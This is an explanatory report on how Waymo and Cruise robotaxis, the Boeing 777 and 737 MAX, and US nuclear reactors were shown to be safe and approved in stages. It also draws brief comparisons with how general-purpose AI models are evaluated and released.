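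Human-driven cars are also older on average. Waymo cites a study it conducted with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with recent human-driven models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims.

The benchmark also includes an estimate of injury crashes that people never report to the police, about 32% of the total. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries doesn't use the correction. Another concern is that robotaxis sometimes travel empty, which could lower their injury count. Waymo points out that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by about as much as injury crashes.

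Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written widely on driverless car safety, argues that a good average safety record is not enough, because a car could still drive negligently in particular situations or shift risk onto vulnerable people. Waymo's record is reassuring about pedestrians, with 93% fewer injury crashes, but less reassuring about negligent driving.

These results don't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to tell, and it doesn't report deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would be just short of what Kalra and Paddock's test requires, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, so it is only a rough guide to city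 streets.

Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulation covered crashes that humans had caused, so it can't reveal new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

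### Freeways and school buses

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). The company's crash comparison covered only surface streets, so it offered little evidence about how safe the cars would be on freeways.

In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's June recall filing described more than a dozen such cases, and that the company later resumed freeway rides. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

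The DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on California's freeways on 11 November, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too but continued testing there with specialists at the wheel, in effect returning its freeway operations to the first stage.

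*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo had already updated how its cars respond to police directing traffic but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV therefore acted before anyone was hurt, and left the city service running. But the evidence for Waymo's summer restart was too weak, because the restart relied on a fix that later failed.

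Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. In December 2025 it issued a recall because its cars sometimes drove past buses that were letting children on or off, when drivers must stop. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency began examining the fix on 6 November 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The fix didn't solve the problem, though it may still have helped, since the fleet was also driving more miles. Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

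### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, stopped, and then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had intended to rely on the video to show what happened and had not mentioned the dragging. It also found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing the whole video clearly.

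On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and the following month General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service.

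A company that reports its own results has the most reason to leave something out when the result could end a rollout stage. Even if Quinn Emanuel was right that nobody planned to hide the video, the DMV lacked the most important fact about the crash. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring complete recordings and sensor data within a fixed time, and by collecting reports from people outside the company. California has moved in this direction. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue notices when a driverless car appears to break traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech.

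### What is different about general-purpose models

A driverless car has a defined task: to carry people along roads without hitting anything or breaking the law. A general-purpose model might correct an essay in one session and control a company's servers in the next, so a developer can't add up sessions the way Waymo adds up miles.

Miles aren't all alike either, as the freeway incidents showed, but Waymo can sort them by city and type of road. It can also compare its crash rate in each group with that of human drivers, because governments have counted crashes and miles for decades. AI developers could similarly compare a model's error rate with that of human staff on narrow jobs, such as answering billing questions, but no comparable human rate exists for the gravest risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

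Outsiders can also notice a car's failures more easily than a model's, which may appear only in logs that the model's developer controls. Other drivers, for example, filmed the Waymo car trying to pass the police.

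## How aviation certifies aircraft and widens their use

A robotaxi company can begin with a few cars in one city and count their crashes as the fleet grows. An airliner may carry 200 people on its first commercial flight, so its manufacturer has to supply most of the safety evidence before then.

### Type certification

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft's design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides which rules the design must meet. The manufacturer must then show that the design meets them, through analysis, tests or both, and the FAA accepts or rejects that evidence. If the design has a new feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it after asking for public comments.

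Much of the evidence comes from safety assessments. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and rate the effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the rating, the rarer the failure has to be and the more protection the design needs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and is independent of the FAA. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that manufacturers and their suppliers do these assessments and the FAA reviews them.

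The FAA continues to monitor an aircraft after certifying it. If problems appear in service, it can ground the fleet or issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition on every aircraft of that type.

### Where one in a billion comes from

A catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. According to the training company Sofema (2024), serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. Regulators reasoned that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. As Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* describes, they then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that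 could each cause a fatal accident, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The figure of 100 conditions is an assumption, so an aircraft with 300 could have three times the intended risk even if every condition met its limit. Still, anyone can check the calculation, and it starts from an observed rate.

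Nobody can fly test aircraft for billions of hours, so engineers calculate the failure rate from the reliability of the parts. If two sensors fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance that Boeing later used for the 737 MAX, advises designers to combine backups with other protections, such as isolating systems from one another, because one method is seldom enough.

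This calculation doesn't work for software. A program doesn't wear out, and every copy has the same mistakes from the first day, so two computers running it will fail on the same input. Regulators therefore look at how rigorously developers built the software instead of asking for a failure rate. Under the industry standard DO-178C, software that could cause a catastrophe has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. For the most critical software, developers must trace every requirement through to code and tests, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These checks can show that a program meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are safe.

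### Permission to fly further on two engines

If one engine fails on a twin-engine aircraft, the other has to last until the aircraft can land. US rules normally keep these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. In 1985, the FAA began allowing longer distances under a programme called ETOPS, for extended operations. According to a timeline from Boeing (2018), the limit rose to 120 minutes that year and to 180 minutes in 1988.

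The permitted distance depends on how often the engines shut down in flight. The FAA's current *Appendix K* normally requires an aircraft and engine combination to have 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world's fleet before approval. For 120-minute approval, it can have at most 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. Federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile lower that limit to 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 for most longer distances. The fleet must keep meeting its limit after approval, and each airline also needs approval for its own maintenance and procedures.

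| Permitted time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 114 million |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the engines fail independently and the remaining engine has to run for the full permitted time. At the 180-minute limit, the chance that either engine fails during the flight is about 1 in 3,100, and the chance that the other fails in the next three hours is about 1 in 17,000. The FAA more than offset the risk of the longer distance by tightening the shutdown limit. If it had extended the distance to 180 minutes but left the shutdown limit at 0.05, the combined risk would have been about 1 in 8 million.

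The weakest assumption is independence, because contaminated fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake could stop both engines.

### How the Boeing 777 skipped the waiting period

Boeing wanted its new 777 to have 180-minute approval from its first day in service, before any airline had flown it. FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) let the company replace airline experience with five kinds of evidence:

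- Boeing had to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules had required only that the aircraft could fly safely after one.
- It had to remove the known causes of shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft.
- It had to test those fixes, run an engine through 3,000 cycles, and fly a complete aircraft on 1,000 flights that simulated airline service.
- The number and types of failures in testing had to match what the FAA would expect from aircraft that already had 180-minute approval.
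- Boeing had to track every problem that could affect the safety of long flights and prove that it had fixed each one before approval.

The FAA chose these tests partly because, on aircraft it had already assessed for extended flights, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 cycles.

One critic objected that no test programme could demonstrate such low failure rates statistically. The FAA agreed and left a required shutdown rate out of the conditions. If the 1,000 flights had each lasted three hours without a shutdown, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.5 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, 25 times the permitted rate. The FAA relied instead on finding and fixing the causes of failure. It argued that the problems that made new aircraft unreliable were mostly design or manufacturing faults, not random breakdowns, and that more extensive testing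 could have exposed them.

Another critic proposed approving the 777 for 120 minutes at first and extending this to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours, or 50,000 if the engines used new technology. The FAA responded to doubts about new aircraft by citing the Airbus A320. Four months after the A320 entered service, its shutdown rate was 0.14, seven times the 180-minute limit, but a year later the rate had fallen below the limit. The fleet had only two shutdowns in two years, so the high early rate mostly reflected how little it had flown. However, two shutdowns are also too few to show that the aircraft had been reliable from the start.

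European regulators were more cautious. The journalist Guy Norris reported that they would initially allow the 777 no more than 120 minutes and wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before approving 180 minutes for the version with General Electric engines.

The FAA approved the 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport in time for its first passenger flights in June 1995, and the aircraft's later record supports that decision. By December 2011, 777s had made more than 2 million flights on extended routes, according to Boeing (2011), and the FAA had raised the limit to as much as 330 minutes. Defense Daily put the engine shutdown rate on extended routes at about 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours, half the maximum allowed for 180-minute approval, though that figure covers twin-engine aircraft generally.

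The assumption that engines fail independently proved wrong once, in January 2008, when ice in the fuel system cut power to both engines of a British Airways 777 approaching Heathrow. The plane landed short of the runway, and everyone on board survived. Measuring how often single engines shut down could not have predicted that both would lose power together.

### How the 737 MAX passed certification

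The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. Two sensors measured this angle, but MCAS could activate on a reading from just one.

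Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below catastrophic. The NTSB found that this rating assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would easily recognise the problem, counter it immediately without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could activate MCAS. In a real failure, the control column would also shake and the crew would get warnings about speed and altitude. The simulator pilots therefore had an easier problem than the crews who later faced a failed sensor.

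Boeing also had evidence that the assumptions were wrong. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the result in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

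In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing failed to submit certification documents about changes that significantly increased the system's power to lower the nose. Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept its rating at "major". FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision, but the agency's certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't, according to Courthouse News. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the pilots who were supposed to correct its failures didn't know it existed.

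Some of the people who checked the design for the FAA worked for Boeing, because the FAA delegates part of its certification work to authorised employees of the manufacturer. This gives the FAA access to expertise it may lack, but the manufacturer has an interest in the outcome. The House staff found that one such employee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

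A later audit by the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But HSToday reports that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Stricter enforcement of the existing process might not have caught the problem. More rigorous programming would not have helped much either, because MCAS responded as designed, but to a false reading.

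### Why the MAX kept flying after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had the same fault the day before, but a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut electrical power to the stabiliser controls. In an emergency directive on 7 November, the FAA told crews to use a revised version of this procedure.

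In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of an expected 4,800-aircraft fleet. The House staff give that life as 30 years, but Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45. The House staff also say the estimate allowed for the emergency directive, while a Dow Jones report republished by ProgramBusiness as *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) says it assumed no FAA intervention.

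If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15 accidents would mean about one every 29 million flight hours. That rate is roughly 35 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition.

The FAA let flights continue because it expected the directive to protect passengers until Boeing changed the software, which it thought would happen by July 2019. Ali Bahrami, its head of safety, later told House staff that "Pilots are part of the system". The FAA's own figures made a short delay look fairly safe, because with fewer than 400 of the expected 4,800 aircraft in service, they implied about a 2% chance of another crash in the seven months before the fix.

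But the estimate assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. By December, two crews had faced the fault. One crashed, and the other recovered with help from a third pilot. If half of all crews failed, the same calculation would predict about one crash before July. Two crews are too few to establish a failure rate, but they were a strong reason to doubt the 1 in 100 figure and ground the aircraft until someone had checked that figure.

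On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The NTSB's account of the flight data suggests that the crew cut power to the stabiliser, as the procedure directed, but the nose was still trimmed down. Power later came back on, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died.

China, Britain and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days. On 12 March, the FAA said that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the MAX the next day, after satellite data showed similarities between the two flights and a part from the wreckage showed that the wing flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to activate. The FAA had waited for proof of danger, as the people in charge of Challenger had on the night before its launch. The FAA already knew that MCAS needed a redesign, so it should have required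 Boeing to show that the MAX was safe to fly in the meantime.

### What Boeing had to fix

The FAA (2020) identified seven safety issues that Boeing had to address before the MAX could return to service. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once each time it detected a steep angle, and to leave the pilots able to control the aircraft's pitch. Boeing also added monitoring that could shut down false stabiliser commands from the flight computers, so that safety in such a failure would not depend on how fast a pilot reacted. The remaining changes covered crew procedures and training, sensor maintenance, and a warning for when the sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended this warning to be standard, but most MAX aircraft lacked it.

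By August 2020, more than 40 FAA staff working full time on the review had spent over 60,000 hours on it, including about 50 hours of their own flight or simulator tests. They had also analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests. A separate board of experts who had not worked on the original certification reviewed the changes, and foreign regulators made their own assessments. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020.

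Boeing still did most of the testing, and its influence remained a concern. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. This undermined the evidence about whether pilots would react quickly enough, an assumption that had failed before, although the redesigned system depended less on fast reactions.

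### The reforms in 2026

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which added requirements for safety assessments and for studying how people use aircraft systems. The FAA (2024) later revised its general rules on system safety assessments.

The FAA now does more of the checking itself. When it certified the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It also required a redesigned engine anti-ice system because the old one could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure.

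The FAA then certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that no earlier commercial aircraft had been certified under all of the 2020 law's requirements, and that the MAX 10 made nearly 1,000 test flights before approval. It has an improved system for measuring the angle of the oncoming air. From October 2027, newly certified 737s must have similar protections, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

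The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. In 2019 it took over issuing the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery, but it has since let Boeing issue these certificates again, according to Value The Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The certificates cover only whether each aircraft is fit to fly, not whether the design is safe. Delegating them is less risky than delegating judgments about a new system, as long as the FAA keeps inspecting the factories.

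### How far the comparison with AI holds

Aircraft designs change slowly, so a fleet can build a record that remains relevant for years, while AI companies replace their models too quickly for that. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that even in aviation, one change can make an old assessment misleading. An AI developer that gives a model more permissions should repeat every safety assessment that assumed the old limits, and tell everyone who relied on the earlier results.

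When the FAA approved the 777 early, it had records from earlier fleets showing how soon most causes of engine shutdowns appeared. AI developers have no comparable record for serious failures, so the 777's approval is a weak precedent for releasing AI models on test evidence alone. Developers could start such a record by publishing, for each incident, how long the model had been in use and how much work it had done before the failure appeared.

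The aviation industry also learns from failures in public. Investigators from Indonesia, Ethiopia and the United States studied the Boeing 737 MAX crashes using flight recorders that the company did not control. After an AI incident, the developer usually controls the logs. California's reporting rule doesn't give an independent investigator the evidence needed to find the cause.

The biggest difference between aircraft and AI systems is that hardly anyone tries to make aircraft fail. Aviation deals with saboteurs and hijackers mainly through security, not by estimating how often they will succeed. An engine's past shutdown rate predicts next year's well because nobody is searching for a way to stop it, whereas attackers do search for ways around a model's safeguards. A limit on failures per hour could make sense for an AI system's accidental errors, such as deleting a customer's files, but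 not for deliberate misuse.

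## How nuclear reactors are licensed against rare accidents

Regulators licensed the first nuclear power stations with almost no operating record to judge them by, and nobody was willing to melt a reactor core as a test. Boeing, by contrast, could fly a new 777 a thousand times before airlines carried passengers in it. Nuclear regulators at first required each reactor design to withstand a fixed list of accidents, and later also calculated how likely the worst accidents were.

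### Designing for accidents on a list

A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, initially at about 7% of full power, so it can melt if cooling fails. Until 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. For safety, the agency relied on design-basis accidents, conservative design and defence in depth (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

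A design-basis accident is one that the plant must withstand without endangering the public, such as a sudden break in a large cooling pipe. Engineers assumed it would happen, however unlikely it was, and used pessimistic values for temperatures, flows and the strength of materials. The safety margin was the gap between the conditions the accident would create and the conditions the plant could withstand. Defence in depth meant placing several barriers between the fuel and the public, including emergency cooling and a containment building around the reactor. In 1967, the US Atomic Energy Commission widened its use of the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one part fails.

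A regulator can apply these rules without knowing how often pipes break. But the rules protect the public only against accidents that somebody thought to list, and they don't show how much risk remains.

The AEC could not reliably estimate the risk of a severe accident. In 1957, a government laboratory estimated that one could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. Experts guessed that the chance was about one in a million per reactor each year, but the AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. For an update in the mid-1960s, one method gave an estimate as high as one major accident in 500 years of operation, while another put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. Staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

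In 1966, experts realised that the molten core of a large reactor might also break through the containment building, so a single accident could breach two barriers. The industry could no longer call widespread damage impossible, only very unlikely, and it needed a better way to show how unlikely it was.

### Working out the odds with an event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks down an accident that has never happened into smaller failures that engineers have observed. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failed system and traces the failure back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could have caused it. Engineers estimate the probability of each step, using records where they exist, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

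Suppose a cooling pipe leaks once in 100 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Either of two emergency pumps can keep the core cool, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the core melts, the containment fails 1 time in 10.

| What happens after the leak | Frequency per reactor-year if the pumps fail independently | Frequency if one pump failure in ten disables both |
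|---|---|---|
| A pump works | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| Both pumps fail, containment holds | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 103,000 |
| Both pumps and containment fail | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 925,000 |

If the pumps fail independently, the core melts once in a million reactor-years. In the last column, one pump failure in ten has a common cause, such as a technician setting the valves on both pumps wrongly, and the core melts almost 11 times as often. Adding a third identical pump would cut the melt rate 100-fold if all failures were independent, but by only about 7% if one in ten had a common cause, because the same mistake would disable all three pumps.

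Different assumptions about common causes can produce enormously different estimates. Around 1970, General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor, which made General Electric's figure very hard to believe.

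### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk from a whole power station. His team of about 60 people analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to 100. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the final version of the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400, in October 1975. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

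With 100 reactors, that would mean a core melt about every 200 years. The executive summary gave the public a more comforting picture, comparing deaths from nuclear accidents favourably with deaths from car crashes and hurricanes. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Jim Lehrer summarised the main finding as a danger about equal to that of a meteor hitting a city.

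The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supported the method but criticised how Rasmussen's team had used it. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. They thought its range for the core melt rate, one in 4,000 to one in 100,000, was too narrow because it allowed for an error of only a factor of five either way.

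One of the reviewers' examples was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. If the rods failed independently, the chance was one in a trillion. If 1% of single failures affected all three, it was one in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in 2 million, 500 times higher, and there was no good reason to prefer either method. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind", and advised giving a range when the evidence can't support a single number.

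They also doubted that the study had covered every important accident. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety systems that should have been independent, partly because builders had not kept the systems' cables apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all 11 pressure relief valves and were adding water with a pump too small for the job. They regained control of the valves in time. The study had not made clear that fire was an important way for an accident to start.

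When Rasmussen's team analysed the Browns Ferry fire, they treated the failure of the last four valves as random, although the valves had run out of compressed air. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

In 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a senior official recalled that the decision had "a chilling effect on the staff". The electricity industry's research institute (EPRI) thought Lewis's group had been too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study probably overstated the risk and that, if it understated it, it did so by a factor of less than four.

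### What Three Mile Island confirmed

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation escaped.

The accident confirmed one of the study's most useful findings, that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC did not adequately reflect this finding in its research and regulation. The study's reputation recovered, and Wellock credits it with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident.

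The accident was harder to reconcile with the study's estimate of how often cores melt. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in 500 reactor-years, roughly the American experience at that point, is 2.5%. At one per 4,000, the pessimistic end of the study's range, it is 12%. The accident supports the reviewers' view that the range was too narrow, though a single accident can't prove the estimate wrong. The reviewers were mistaken, however, in thinking that the study had probably underrated operators' ability to bring an accident under control. At Three Mile Island, the operators made the accident worse.

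Three Mile Island also strengthened the case for keeping different kinds of barrier. In the 1960s, General Electric had wanted to rely more on emergency cooling and relax containment requirements. During the accident, operators overrode the emergency cooling because they misunderstood what was wrong, but the containment did not depend on their understanding.

### How often cores have melted

According to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, estimates of core damage by the early 2000s ranged from one event per 20,000 reactor-years to one per 50,000. The observed rate is higher by most counts, but people disagree about what to include.

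The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, lists three significant accidents in over 20,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. An earlier count by IMechE, a British engineering institution, included the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British reactor that produced plutonium for weapons. A critic's list in CleanTechnica's *Nuclear Power Is Not Safe* (2019) counts each damaged reactor at Fukushima separately and adds several smaller accidents and accidents at early experimental reactors.

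| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 3 accidents | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The same accidents, counted by reactor | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| IMechE | 3 accidents | 14,000 | 1 in 4,600 |
| CleanTechnica | 11 | 17,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

Three accidents are too few to give a precise rate, and are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one per 2,300 reactor-years to one per 32,000. If the true rate were one per 20,000, the chance of at least three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be 8%. If it were one per 50,000, the chance would be under 1%.

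Fukushima's three meltdowns can reasonably count as one accident when measuring how often disasters happen. Three is the better count for checking per-reactor estimates, although one tsunami caused all of them. Visualizing Energy argues that the overall record exaggerates today's risk, because most cases of core damage happened in the industry's early years, many of them at research reactors, and technology and regulation have since improved. That is partly right, but people could have made the same argument in 2010, a year before Fukushima. The estimates from the early 2000s may be accurate for the best plants, but they were probably too low for the world's reactors as a whole.

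### From safety goals to working figures

After Three Mile Island, the NRC set out to define how safe a reactor should be. It published draft goals in 1982, tested them for two years from 1983, and adopted a final policy in August 1986. Under the policy, the risk that a reactor accident would quickly kill an average person living nearby should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. A similar goal limits the risk of dying from cancer caused by a reactor to 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes. The goals limit marginal risk relative to the other risks people face, rather than relative to the risk from other reactors.

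Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allows a risk of about 5 in 10 million. Designers can't easily work from that number, because the risk a reactor poses depends on the weather and on where people live, so the NRC also uses figures for the reactor itself. NRC (1997) describes a staff proposal to use one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years and one large, early release of radiation per 100,000 reactor-years. If such a release would kill 3% of the people living nearby, the second figure means that each person nearby has a 3 in 10 million chance of being killed by one each year, which meets the goal.

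These figures are easier to check against experience than the AEC's old guess of one in a million. If all 436 reactors that IMechE counted worldwide only just met the core damage figure, one of them would suffer core damage about every 23 years. The NRC says its safety goals are "goals" and not limits, so a plant that misses one does not automatically have to shut down.

### Starting a reactor in stages

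Under the traditional American process, a company needs one approval to build a reactor and another to operate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also issue a combined licence for both, but it must then confirm before fuel loading that the finished plant meets criteria listed in the licence. Either way, the operator brings the reactor up to full power in steps and checks the results of each step before starting the next.

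| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | The NRC reviews the site and preliminary design, then building starts | Design errors, bad welds and misplaced cables |
| Operating licence | The NRC reviews the final design, and staff test systems without nuclear fuel | Pumps, valves and alarms that don't work |
| Fuel loading | Staff load the fuel and watch for unexpected radiation | Misplaced fuel and faulty instruments |
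| Low power | Staff start the chain reaction and hold it at up to about 5% of full power | Whether the core and control rods behave as calculated |
| Rising power | Staff test the plant at levels such as 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | Poor cooling, vibration, and bad responses to a sudden shutdown |

At Vogtle 3 in Georgia, the NRC allowed fuel loading in August 2022, the chain reaction began in March 2023, and commercial operation followed that July.

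Low power limits the harm from a mistake because the core has built up much less radioactive material and produces much less heat after shutdown. But whether low power is safer depends on the reactor's design. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test that began at about 6% of full power, partly because that type of reactor was especially unstable at low power.

Start-up tests are good at finding faults that appear whenever equipment is used, but they reveal almost nothing about rare combinations of failures. By the rule of three, six months without core damage rules out only core-damage rates above six a year. The reactor damaged at Three Mile Island had passed its start-up tests and been in commercial service for three months before the accident. Fukushima's oldest reactor had run for 40 years before the tsunami, and no start-up test could have shown what a wave that size would do. Regulators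 depend on calculation, safety margins and review for these risks.

### A committee that advises in public

Much of that review comes from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time group of experts that US law requires the NRC to have. Its members have experience in areas such as reactor operation, accident analysis and materials, and they do not work for the company seeking a licence. The committee can't block a licence, but it publishes its advice, so outsiders can see when the NRC disagrees with it. In a 1996 letter, for example, it recommended making core damage frequency a fundamental safety goal (NRC 1998), but the commissioners later declined to give the prevention of core damage that status.

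The committee's role is now shrinking. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to license reactors faster. In November 2026, the NRC issued a rule that focuses the committee on new kinds of reactor and other issues important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the change. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, writes that the rule ends mandatory committee review for 85 licence renewals.

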